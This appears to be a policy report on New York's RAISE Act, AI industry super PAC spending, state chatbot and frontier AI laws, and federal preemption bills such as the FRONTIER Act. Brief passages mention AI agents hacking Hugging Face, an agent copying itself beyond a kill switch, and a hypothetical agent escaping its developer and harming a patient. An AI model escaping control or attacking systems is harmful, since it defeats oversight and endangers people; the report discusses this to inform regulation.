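Leading the Future had promised to oppose Bores whatever happened to the bill, so its threat gave him no reason to give way. Being attacked for the bill also gave him good reason to be seen defending it. In December, he and Gounardes won back the 72-hour deadline and some other provisions.

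The Associated Press reports that Leading the Future opposed the original proposal but accepted the version that Hochul signed. It then spent about $8 million against the bill's sponsor. The spending makes more sense as a warning to legislators elsewhere than as an attempt to change New York's law.

### Did it deter other legislators?

Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive and founder of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Fortune that such campaigns are "partly about sending a signal to other politicians". Here the signal would be that anyone who promotes AI regulation without the industry's input will become a target. Bores's supporters feared the same thing. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post, the industry wanted to show that anyone who stood up to it was "doomed". After the primary, an opinion article in Common Dreams concluded that the approach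 "may be working".

The winner's record is the best argument against concluding that the campaign worked. Lasher co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on new data centres. Before the vote, Carson had called him "very good on AI issues too" and said, "We win either way." In his victory speech, Lasher told the two AI companies that he would not take his cues from either of them on protecting children, jobs and the environment. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that he has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Leading the Future also wants federal rules, but not aggressive ones.

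Lasher's victory may have weakened the warning, because it showed that a politician could vote for a frontier safety law and still go to Congress. But he had not led the fight for the bill, and he had powerful allies. A state legislator could reasonably conclude that voting for such a bill is safe but leading the fight for it is risky. That would matter because frontier safety bills depend on a few sponsors who know the subject well.

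Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, sponsored an AI transparency bill that the White House pressed him to drop. He refused, campaigned against AI super PACs and technology oligarchs, and won his state Senate race the same day Bores lost. "The Senate gives me a larger opportunity" to keep working on AI, he told Axios. His case shows that a Republican could support AI regulation and still win, though the pressure on him came mainly from the White House. Illinois legislators later passed a frontier AI law that requires outside audits.

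These examples cannot rule out deterrence, because legislators who decide against sponsoring a bill don't announce it, and those who speak to reporters tend to be the defiant ones. Bores warned that the spending would discourage others in state legislatures and in Congress, but nobody has yet surveyed them. Because of Public First, a sponsor who expects $8 million of attacks may now also expect some help, at least in a race that attracts national attention. Kovacevich doubts that there will be another such race.

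Leading the Future has not consistently opposed politicians who support AI regulation. In the autumn it spent $200,000 supporting Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas, a co-sponsor of the federal AI Kill Switch Act.

### How little the money bought in 2026

The AI super PACs have a good record in primaries. In July, CNBC counted 25 wins among the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed, with two still to face voters. But AI groups mostly support incumbents, who usually win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) makes the same criticism of the cryptocurrency industry's claim to a 92% success rate. The industry's super PAC, Fairshake, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

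The two AI networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, 42% of it for or against Bores, according to Sledge. Leading the Future was more cautious in the general election, spending about $10 million, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent in a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races also lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites, so the safety groups had little success with Republicans there. Public First nevertheless called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

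Some of Leading the Future's own donors had doubts before November. Conway's spokesman said Conway regretted giving money, and Brockman pulled a $25 million donation after protests by OpenAI staff. Hashim and Irwin report both, and also found that the group raised nothing between July and September. They write for Transformer, whose reporting on the PAC helped stir up the protests, so they are not detached observers. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

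The elections provide no new evidence about why Bores lost in June, but they make Leading the Future's threats less frightening. White argues that crypto super PACs get much of their power in Congress from lawmakers' fear of them, and the same is probably true of Leading the Future. The group ended the campaign with just over $20 million, enough to repeat its attack on Bores twice but far less than it had at the start.

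Kovacevich doubts that AI is a top priority for voters. The research firm Blue Rose found that AI had risen faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39. Where AI did help decide races in November, it was mostly because of local concerns. According to Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, voters' anger about data centres helped Democrats win control of Congress. Concerns about chatbots and bioweapons played little part.

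## Did child-safety bills crowd out frontier bills in the states?

New York enacted three laws on chatbots and AI toys between May 2025 and November 2026, and at least one of the RAISE Act's two sponsors backed each of them. States passed many more chatbot laws than frontier safety laws in 2026, but frontier laws also spread to new states and grew stricter. Some bills covered both child safety and catastrophic risk, and most of them failed.

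### New York's laws on chatbots and toys

In 2024 Senator Kristen Gonzalez, a Democrat who chairs the Senate's Internet and Technology Committee, introduced two bills on chatbots. The Legislature put parts of them into the state budget in May 2025, according to the New York State Senate's *Senator Kristen Gonzalez’s Leading Chatbot Liabilities Legislation Included in 25-26 State Budget* (2025). The resulting rules, which protect adults as well as children, require a companion chatbot to remind users that it is not human and to offer crisis resources to those who express suicidal thoughts. Bores spoke in favour of the rules, arguing that the reminder interrupts the process of becoming attached to a machine, according to BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors* (2025).

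Gonzalez's next bill was stricter. She introduced it in January 2026 after developing it with Attorney General Letitia James and Common Sense Media, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots* (2026), and Bores sponsored it in the Assembly. The bill became the law signed in October, which bans a dozen companion features for users under 18. Companies must also check users' ages and offer at least one method that does not rely only on a government ID, according to Yanes's *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026) reports that Bores cited the death of Adam Raine when the Assembly voted. The Business Council of New York State objected that the bill defined chatbots too broadly and would keep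 minors from useful tools.

On 24 November 2026 Hochul signed a five-year ban on toys with built-in, internet-connected chatbots, such as talking dolls and stuffed animals. Gounardes and Assemblymember Rebecca Kassay sponsored the bill. *Hochul signs five-year ban on AI chatbot toys in New York* (2026) reports that the governor's office cited a consumer watchdog's tests of toys marketed to children aged 3 to 12. Some toys discussed sexual topics in detail or suggested where a child might find matches, and their safeguards weakened as conversations went on. The ban takes effect 90 days after the signing, so shops could still sell the toys over the Christmas season.

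| Law | Sponsors | How it passed | Hochul signed it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion rules (S3008C) | Gonzalez, whose bills supplied provisions | In the state budget | May 2025 | Requires reminders that the bot is not human and help for suicidal users |
| RAISE Act | Gounardes and Bores | Senate 58–1, then the Assembly | December 2025 | After the March 2026 rewrite, requires safety plans and incident reports |
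| Chatbot limits for minors (S9051B/A10379C) | Gonzalez and Bores | Unanimously in both chambers | October 2026 | Bans 12 features and requires age checks |
| Chatbot toy ban (S9408A/A11144B) | Gounardes and Kassay | As a separate bill | November 2026 | Bans making, distributing or selling the toys for five years |

The child-safety bills do not seem to have delayed the RAISE Act or lost it votes. The companion rules needed no separate floor vote because they were part of the budget, and the Legislature passed the RAISE Act about five weeks later. On 10 March 2026 Gounardes and Bores joined Gonzalez to call for the chatbot limits (New York State Senate, *NY Lawmakers and Common Sense Media Demand Passage of Online Protections*, 2026), and the Assembly passed the chapter amendment to the RAISE Act the next day. Gonzalez could have used her committee to hold up the RAISE Act, which spent 11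 weeks there in 2025, but her own chatbot bill took 18 weeks to get from introduction to a Senate vote. The same legislators, elected in 2024, supported both bills almost unanimously.

MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* offers the best case that other AI bills replaced frontier bills in New York. It describes the 2026 session as "a shift from regulating AI developers to regulating how AI is used". Besides the children's bills, legislators passed limits on personalised pricing and a requirement that larger employers report AI's effect on jobs. The only new frontier bill they passed was the chapter amendment.

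This is weaker evidence than it looks. Legislators had just finished rewriting a frontier law that would not take effect until 2027, so they had little reason to start another. They also imposed a duty on developers by passing a bill from Gounardes and Bores that requires developers of generative AI to disclose their training data. The technology industry had lobbied against both that bill and the RAISE Act in 2025, according to City & State's *It was a pretty good year for regulating AI in New York* (2026).

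The most prominent AI bill to fail that session was Gonzalez's New York AI Act, a broad bill on algorithmic discrimination that would have required independent audits of high-risk systems. The Senate passed it, but the Assembly did not. If Gonzalez's child-safety bill displaced anything, it was her own discrimination bill.

The children's laws have stronger remedies than the RAISE Act. The chatbot limits, which cover a chatbot that tells a 15-year-old it loves them, let the attorney general seek $25,000 per violation and the destruction of AI models trained on unlawfully collected data. Levy adds that the penalties can include shutting the chatbot down. The toy ban allows fines of $15,000 a day for each violation, so a company that sold a banned toy for a year could owe about $5.5 million. The amended RAISE Act caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million. It gives the attorney general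 no power to seek a court order, so the state cannot use it to hold back a model, even one that its developer's own tests show can help make a nerve agent.

Drafting explains some of this contrast. Hochul's stated objection to the June 2025 bill was that it was vague, whereas the children's laws ban particular features and a particular product. A company can easily check whether a toy is banned, but there is no agreed list of features that make a frontier model catastrophic. The contrast fits the dilution hypothesis, but the timing suggests that child safety didn't cause the dilution. Hochul and the sponsors agreed on the terms of the weaker RAISE Act in December 2025, a month before Gonzalez introduced the chatbot limits.

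### The kill switch and RAISE Act 2.0

On 21 September 2026, when she introduced DIGIT's deputy director, Hochul said New York might explore "AI kill switches", which would let a company or the government turn off a model in an emergency. Edwards (2026), in *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI*, calls the announcement "a significant about-face", since Hochul had weakened the RAISE Act the previous December.

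The idea resembles the shutdown requirement in SB 1047, the vetoed California bill. A kill switch could be fairly simple for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because the developer can already cut off access. It would do much less once someone has published or stolen the model's weights, or once an agent has copied itself elsewhere. A law would also have to specify who may order a shutdown and on what evidence. The shutdown, as well as the emergency, could harm a hospital that relied on the model.

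Another proposal, the TERMINATOR Act, appeared the same day. It would build on the state's AI safeguards in several significant ways (Clark, 2026, *AI 'kill switches' and the TERMINATOR Act*).

Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced RAISE Act 2.0 (S10731) at the end of October. StateScoop describes a bill that goes beyond both the amended law and the June 2025 bill:

- It would cover companies that develop frontier models and have spent more than $1 billion on development over three years.
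- Independent examiners, licensed by the state, would evaluate companies' safety practices and risk assessments.
- Companies would report every quarter on how much of their AI research they have automated, and within 72 hours on any significant increase in a model's risk.
- DIGIT could limit the computing power that a developer uses for training and automated research, where that is necessary to reduce catastrophic risk.
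- The attorney general could ask a court to stop dangerous activity, including by restricting a model's deployment in New York.

The spending test would cover companies that spend heavily on frontier models but earn too little to meet the revenue test. The new bill would fully cover Birch, the hypothetical company with too little revenue to face the amended law's fines, if it had spent $1.2 billion on frontier models over three years. The spending threshold is still far higher than the $100 million in the June 2025 bill.

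The power to limit computing is the largest step, because it could slow the work that comes before a release, whereas the June 2025 bill controlled what a company could release. A limit would also be hard to enforce, because developers can train models in other states. New York's leverage would come from companies wanting to keep operating and selling there. A developer might comply or challenge the state in court.

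Ben Snyder of the advocacy group Encode AI argued for outside examiners by pointing to the July hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He said the outside researchers who investigated it had limited access to company information and only a few days to work. Snyder also told StateScoop that advanced AI's dangers had become "almost like a kitchen table discussion" after a former Anthropic employee posted about them. By autumn 2026, frontier AI had its own shocking events, which Leicht thinks AI policy needs, so supporters of frontier bills no longer had to rely on those from child safety.

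The new bill's sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January 2027, because the Legislature adjourned in June and New York bills lapse at the end of each two-year term. The governor, who refused a deployment ban in 2025, would then have to accept one along with limits on computing. She may be more willing now. When she signed the toy ban, she said AI regulation would be a key topic in her next State of the State address (Wilson, 2026, *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*).

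### Counting bills across the states

Trackers count different things on different dates, so the totals in news reports are not directly comparable. The table below counts states instead of bills. A state counts once in a column if its legislators introduced, or enacted, at least one bill of that type during the year. Frontier bills are those that place duties on developers of frontier models in order to reduce catastrophic risk. A bill that covers both subjects counts in both columns.

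| | Chatbot bills | Frontier bills |
|---|---|---|
| States that enacted one in 2025 | 5: California, Maine, New Hampshire, New York, Utah | 2: California, New York |
| States with one before legislators in 2026 | 34 | 8: Connecticut, Illinois, Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska, New York, Tennessee, Utah |
| States that enacted one in 2026 | At least 10: California, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York, Oregon, Tennessee, Washington | 1 or 2: Illinois, and Connecticut if its frontier rules qualify |

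The figure of 34 states and the list for 2025 come from the Future of Privacy Forum. *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) lists six of the eight frontier states. The chatbot laws of 2026 come from Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a tracker last updated on 20 May, and from later reports of signings. Legislators in Colorado and Hawaii had also passed chatbot bills by then, so the true number may be 12. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), a summary by the start-up advocacy group Engine, counts at least a dozen laws, but that total includes bans on AI therapy and more than one law from the same state.

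The table has no row for bills introduced in 2025. The closest figure is the 589 AI bills on the private sector that the National Conference of State Legislatures tracked that year, a total that covers all subjects combined.

More states enacted chatbot bills than frontier bills, but the success rates are closer than the totals of ten and one or two. Ten of the 34 states with chatbot bills enacted one, which is 29%. Of the seven states where a frontier bill had a real chance in 2026, one or two enacted one, which is 14% or 29%. The seven exclude New York, whose new frontier bill came after its session had ended. With only seven states, a single governor's signature changes the frontier rate by 14 percentage points.

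Botero and Zweifel-Keegan write in a heading that chatbots and child safety "absorb the oxygen in state capitols", but they also report that legislators had "doubled down" on frontier models, with bills in six more states after California and New York acted. Engine counts more than 1,500 AI bills in 45 states that session, so the 98 chatbot bills that the Future of Privacy Forum tracked would be under 7% of the total.

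Engine says broad laws regulating high-risk uses of AI across the economy lost ground instead. Colorado pioneered this model in 2024 but repealed its law in May 2026, before it took effect, and replaced it with a narrower one about notice and disclosure. The Justice Department had joined a lawsuit against the original. Legislators did move from broad bills to narrow ones, as MultiState had reported, but frontier bills are also narrow because they apply to a handful of companies.

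### Why there are so few frontier laws

Raw counts exaggerate the gap between child-safety and frontier bills, partly because of how bills are counted. Public Citizen's tracker has 83 entries, but it lists New York's chatbot limits twice, once for each chamber's bill, and it lists several bills that legislators later merged.

The more important reason is that most of the benefit of a frontier law comes when the first large state passes one. Only a few companies train frontier models, and few states are home to any of them. When California requires a developer to publish a safety plan, people in South Dakota can read it too. An identical South Dakota law would let its own attorney general sue, but it would not produce a second plan. South Dakota would also have little leverage, since a developer could leave a small market more easily than California.

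Chatbot laws work differently from frontier laws. Many companies run chatbots, some of them small, and a state needs its own law if it wants its attorney general to act for a local family. Legislators can also point to parents who want such a law. South Dakota considered SB 168, a bill to protect minors from manipulative chatbots, but it failed.

Many child-safety bills failed, including 38 of the 83 entries in Public Citizen's tracker by 20 May 2026. The Tech Oversight Project (2026) said that large technology companies had "killed or gutted" such bills in one state after another. The group campaigns against those companies, however, and most bills of any kind fail for ordinary reasons such as lack of time. Whatever the cause, the failures show that a focus on child safety did not guarantee a bill's passage, so a plan to pass frontier rules by tying them to child safety could also fail.

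Because of these differences, trends are more informative than totals. The number of states with a frontier safety law rose from none in June 2025 to at least three in 2026. Frontier bills did not decline after the chatbot cases of 2025, contrary to the replacement hypothesis. There might have been more of them without competition from chatbot bills, but the counts are not enough to tell.

### Illinois and Connecticut

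Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. According to Engine, the law follows the transparency requirements of California and New York and adds mandatory audits by outside firms from 2028. Legislators had cut an audit requirement from both the California and New York bills. MultiState says New York's law helped shape the Illinois bill.

An audit would address the main weakness of New York's approach. Suppose Alder, the invented large developer, promises thorough outside testing in its framework, then releases a dangerous model after a rushed test. New York would have to detect the broken promise from documents Alder itself wrote. An auditor with access to Alder's records could find it, if the audit covers the company's compliance with its own plan. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan describe a Michigan bill in which audits have that purpose.

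OpenAI had opposed similar bills but endorsed this one, describing it as a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few large states set a standard that the rest of the market follows. The endorsement is some evidence that audits are workable, since OpenAI will have to pay for them. But self-interest could also easily explain it. The audits were two years away, and three similar state laws are cheaper to comply with than three different ones and give Congress a model that OpenAI can accept.

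The Illinois law is hard to reconcile with the idea that child-safety bills replaced or diluted frontier bills. Legislators passed it in the session with the most chatbot bills, and it was stricter than the laws it copied. It also moved ahead of the state's several bills to protect children from chatbots, all of which were still at the introduction stage on 20 May, according to Public Citizen's tracker.

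Connecticut's legislators failed in two earlier sessions to pass a comprehensive law on developers and users of AI. In 2026 they passed a narrower package, SB 5, which regulates frontier developers, adds rules on chatbots and young people, and creates a regulatory sandbox that lets companies test products under relaxed requirements.

It is unclear how much SB 5's frontier rules require. Engine says Connecticut's SB 5 regulates frontier developers, but it calls Illinois the third state with a law aimed at catastrophic risk, after California and New York, even though Connecticut's legislators had already passed SB 5 by 20 May. Engine apparently does not put SB 5's frontier rules in the same class as those three laws, so the table above counts "1 or 2" frontier laws for 2026.

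Connecticut's SB 5 is the only bill combining child-safety and frontier rules that passed, which makes it the best example of child-safety provisions helping frontier provisions become law. The child-safety rules did not pass on their own either, since a separate chatbot bill, SB 86, failed in the same session. But SB 5 also appealed to several groups, including companies that wanted the sandbox, and it left out the comprehensive rules that had sunk the earlier attempts. Any of these factors could explain why it passed.

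### Bills that joined children and catastrophe

Legislators in four other states wrote bills under which developers would publish two plans, one for catastrophic risks, much as in California, and one for protecting children. Combining them makes practical sense because the same staff can write both plans and the same state office can read them. It also made political sense in Republican-led states, where frontier rules had little support but child safety was popular. Three of the four bills came from such states.

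| State | Combined bill | What happened to it | What happened to separate bills in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | HB 286 | Failed | A chatbot bill, HB 438, also failed |
| Nebraska | LB 1083 | Failed | Chatbot rules became law as part of LB 525 |
| Tennessee | HB 1898/SB 2171 | Passed the House only, as of 20 May | Two chatbot bills became law |
| Illinois | SB 3261/HB 4705 | Not past introduction, as of 20 May | A frontier bill, SB 315, became law |

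Utah's HB 286 has the clearest cause of failure. The White House opposed the bill in February 2026, Doug Fiefia refused to drop it, and it died. The Trump administration had asked Congress to leave state child-safety laws alone, and MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) says this gave states of both parties room to pass them. The administration did not extend that tolerance to HB 286, even though the bill included a plan for protecting children.

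White House pressure may not fully explain why HB 286 failed, since Utah's legislators also let HB 438, a chatbot-only bill, die. Utah's regular session lasts only 45 days, and the state already had a chatbot law from 2025, so legislators may have felt little urgency about either bill. Still, opposition from a Republican White House gave the Republican legislature an unusually strong reason to avoid HB 286.

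Nebraska offers the strongest evidence of any state that child-safety bills replaced frontier bills. Public Citizen records that LB 1083, a frontier bill, failed, but gives no reason. In the same session, legislators merged LB 1185, a bill on chatbots and minors, into another bill, LB 525, which they enacted.

The outcome in Nebraska fits three explanations. The Legislature meets for only 60 days in even-numbered years, so bills compete for time there far more than they do in Albany. Attaching chatbot rules to a bill that was already moving was a quick way to get something passed, and a long bill on frontier developers had no such shortcut. Federal pressure could have led to the same outcome. MultiState reports that attempts at preemption had chilled state AI bills other than those on child safety, and a Nebraska senator could have seen that child-safety bills were safer without hearing from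 the White House. The frontier bill may also simply have lacked committed supporters.

The combined bill got furthest in Tennessee, where it passed the House, which shows that a Republican-led chamber would accept frontier rules in a package with child safety. By 20 May it had not passed the Senate, although two chatbot bills had passed both chambers. One of them, SB 1493, makes it a serious felony to knowingly train an AI system to do things such as provide emotional support, according to Engine. The other orders a study of chatbot regulation. Since legislators were willing to punish chatbot developers as felons, a general reluctance to regulate AI companies evidently does not explain the Senate's failure to pass the combined bill. The frontier rules are an obvious possible reason, but the tracker does not show whether senators objected to them or ran out of time.

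Illinois's SB 3261 would have required both plans and an outside auditor. The Legislature instead passed SB 315, which kept the audits but covered only catastrophic risk. Illinois is led by Democrats, and its legislators had less to fear from the White House than Fiefia did, so they did not need child-safety provisions to make a frontier law acceptable.

Combining frontier rules with child-safety rules has not been a reliable way to pass them. In the Republican-led states, where sponsors most needed the help, combined bills failed to get through the whole legislature. There is somewhat better evidence that legislators traded away frontier rules to pass child-safety rules, because Nebraska and Tennessee both enacted child-safety rules while their frontier rules stalled. But nobody has documented a bargain in either state, and legislators can drop the harder bill without trading it for anything.

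A proper test would need one chamber to vote on the same frontier rules both with and without child-safety provisions. No state has done this. Illinois came closest, because its legislature had both versions before it in the same year, and the state enacted the one without the child-safety provisions.

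## How did the federal fight over state AI laws treat child safety and frontier laws?

Federal attempts to override state AI laws have mostly spared child-safety laws but not frontier laws like the RAISE Act. None has become a statute, and no lawsuit against the RAISE Act had been reported by the end of November 2026. The 2025 proposals would have blocked state frontier safety laws without replacing them. The main 2026 bills would impose federal duties on frontier developers, some of them stricter than New York's.

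### What it takes to override a state law

Congress can preempt state AI laws by listing in a statute the subjects that states may no longer regulate. Even without such a list, a court can strike down a state law that conflicts with the federal one.

Without such a statute, the federal government or a company can still sue, but on other grounds. It might argue that the state law violates the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak, or that the law unduly burdens trade between states.

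The federal government can also make funding conditional on a state's laws. This pressures the state but does not override its laws, since the state can keep them and lose the money. Congress has wide power to set such conditions, but the executive branch has much less room to add ones that Congress did not approve.

An executive order can start all three of the administration's moves against state AI laws, but it cannot cancel a state law. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, made this argument against each move, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

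### The Senate's 99–1 vote

In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The ban had no exemption for laws protecting children. It would also have covered the RAISE Act, which New York's Legislature passed on 12 June while the U.S. Senate was still working on its version of the bill.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican and a sponsor of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), objected to the ban. At the end of June she and Senator Ted Cruz agreed on a five-year version. It exempted state laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's voice or likeness, as long as they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. It did not exempt frontier safety laws.

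Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later. She said it could still let technology companies exploit children, creators and conservatives, and that states should stay free to act until Congress had passed laws such as KOSA. The condition about burdens explains much of her worry, since a company could have argued, for example, that California's rule on reminding minors every three hours that a chatbot is a machine was an undue burden. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 for her amendment to remove the ban, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, opposed.

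Opposition to preemption was weaker than the margin suggests, since Cruz, the ban's main defender in the Senate, voted to remove it once the deal had collapsed. Some opponents also had reasons other than child safety, and 17 Republican governors had asked congressional leaders to drop the ban in defence of states' rights. But New York's frontier bill escaped the ban because a senator who cared about protecting children had turned down an exemption for child-safety laws.

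### The December order and the missing lawsuit

Preemption came up again that autumn, when Trump wanted it in the annual defence bill, but Republicans left it out. Some of them had pushed for compromises that would let states keep laws protecting children or preventing fraud, according to the news report *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. The report also gave the RAISE Act as an example of the laws Trump opposed.

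Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The order directed White House advisers to recommend a statute that would override conflicting state AI laws. It barred them from proposing to override state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure or state governments' own use of AI, but it gave frontier safety laws no such protection.

The exemption for child safety applies only to that recommendation. Broadband Breakfast reports that the order also told the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to sue over state AI laws, and cut states with "onerous" AI laws off from part of a federal broadband programme. Neither clause exempts child safety, so on paper the task force could sue over New York's chatbot limits as easily as over the RAISE Act.

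Soon after the order, the law firm Skadden expected the Commerce Department to classify the RAISE Act as burdensome, thought a Justice Department suit was likely, and warned that New York could lose some federal funding. Nearly a year later, Broadband Breakfast reports suits over only one state AI law, Colorado's original one. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both challenged that law, but the state replaced it before any court had ruled on the challenges.

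New York's law may still face a suit after it takes effect on 1 January 2027, since a court may prefer to wait until the law is in force. California's SB 53 has much the same text and has been in force since January 2026. The lack of any reported suit against SB 53 is therefore better evidence than the lack of one against New York's law that the Justice Department sees these laws as a low priority or hard to challenge.

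Anyone challenging the RAISE Act in court would probably argue that it compels companies to speak, because its main duties are to publish frameworks and reports. An argument that it conflicts with federal law would be much weaker unless Congress passed a statute regulating frontier models, because none exists now.

The Federal Trade Commission has tried to establish that some state AI laws conflict with federal rules. On 1 July 2026 it voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's original one where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the agency has no power to preempt state law. The FTC's theory fits New York's RAISE Act poorly, because the proposal concerns the accuracy of AI output and the act does not tell developers what their models may say.

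### The White House framework and the June trade

The administration sent Congress its recommendations on 20 March 2026. It sought a "minimally burdensome national standard" and a bar on states regulating AI development, which it considered inherently interstate. The proposal would have largely preserved state laws protecting children but overridden the RAISE Act, which regulates the companies that develop models. Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act a week later.

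By June, White House officials were negotiating a more direct trade with senators, according to an Axios report described in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026). The package would block state AI regulation for three years. In exchange, Congress would pass KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and a federal age-verification rule. KOSA would require online platforms to take reasonable care to protect minors, and the NO FAKES Act would give people rights over digital copies of their voice and likeness. Free speech groups objected to the online safety bills. Blackburn led the work on the text.

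Blackburn's change of role fits her 2025 position that states must stay free to act until Congress passed laws such as KOSA, because the White House was now offering KOSA. Her earlier refusal had protected the RAISE Act, but her stated terms left room for a deal that would suspend it.

Such a deal might also have hurt state child-safety laws. The reported terms block "state AI regulation" with no exemption. KOSA is mainly about online platforms, so it would be an imperfect substitute for a state law that forbids a chatbot from telling a 15-year-old that it has feelings. The NO FAKES Act, another part of the exchange, mostly interests performers and has little to do with children. No such package had become law by the end of November.

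### The Great American AI Act

A separate House effort began on 4 June, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act with four colleagues, two from each party. For three years, it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but not state laws on how people use or deploy AI.

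This draft offered a replacement for the state laws it would override. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frontier AI frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million a day. Its definition of catastrophic risk used the same casualty and damage thresholds as New York's. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, traces the new interest in Washington to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's hacking abilities. Before that, Bullock argues, the administration had mostly dealt with AI safety by trying to preempt state laws.

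The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) says the draft "would federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and that state attorneys general could still enforce the federal version. Roll Call points out that the bill made no distinction between federalizing a law and preempting it. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes more cautiously that the wording "could" preempt all three laws, while the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that New York's law would survive. The FAQ is the better guide to what the drafters intended because it comes from the sponsor, although a court would have to interpret the text.

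The federal draft would have left most state chatbot laws in place, because they regulate products offered to the public. New York's bill on disclosing training data would have been at risk. Trahan's office listed a similar California law, AB 2013, among those the draft would override.

Safety groups opposed the preemption clause even where they liked the rest of the draft. Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, called the draft the best federal frontier framework yet but "net-negative as written" because of the clause. Brad Carson of Public First, who also leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the draft turned a floor on state AI legislation into a federal ceiling. His group ran advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state.

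### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan responded with a narrower bill, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act (FRONTIER Act). In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte presents the bill as one part of the earlier draft.

*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) borrows from New York's law as well as California's. Large developers would have to register and provide the same contact and ownership details that New York requires. The federal fine for not registering would be $10,000 a day, ten times New York's.

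In several other ways the bill is stricter than the New York law:

- The middle tier of duties would cover developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Birch, the invented company that escapes New York's main duties, would qualify if it had spent that much.
- Large developers would need an outside audit every year.
- The biggest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a federally licensed verifier to judge whether their precautions are good enough.
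- The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days at first and then for renewable periods of 90 days.
- Fines could reach $1 million a day for each violation, and $10 million a day for defying a suspension.

The FRONTIER Act would also close the worst gap in New York's incident reporting. In the invented Alder example, the company's agent escaped on a Monday morning, but New York's reporting deadlines did not start until Alder learned on Tuesday that a hospital patient had been hurt. The bill treats losing control of a model as a critical safety incident, so Alder would have 72 hours from Monday morning to report the escape. It would have 24 hours to tell the police once it realised that the escape could kill somebody. Theft of model weights would also count, even if nobody was hurt.

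The bill's enforcement has weak points. A verifier could recommend corrections, and the developer would have to describe its response, but only a suspension order would force the developer to make them. That order is the bill's strongest power, and only the Secretary, a political appointee, could issue it. State attorneys general could opt in and sue for fines or an injunction, but not over a violation the US attorney general was already pursuing, and a later federal suit would put the state's case on hold.

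Under Section 9 of the bill, no state could "adopt or enforce" a requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. Another clause preserves state laws "specifically relating to the protection of minors", including rules on sexual content, self-harm, age checks and parental controls. New York could therefore keep its chatbot limits and toy ban but would lose its requirements for frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports. The auditing area also includes registration, so DIGIT's register would probably be blocked too.

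The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the bill overrides existing state laws. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* describes the bill as taking precedence over new state laws "going forward", which could suggest that existing ones survive. But the bill also bars states from enforcing such obligations, and a ban on enforcement would add little if it covered only future laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) settles the sponsors' intent by listing SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets of the clause.

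Section 9 has no start date of its own, while large developers would get a year after enactment to publish their federal frameworks. On a plain reading, New York could lose its law months before the federal duties began. The three areas do not include a direct ban on releasing a dangerous model, so New York could argue that it was free to pass the deployment ban it dropped in 2025, or the limits on computing power in RAISE Act 2.0, even though it could no longer require a report. A developer would answer that such a law conflicts with the federal suspension power, and a court might agree.

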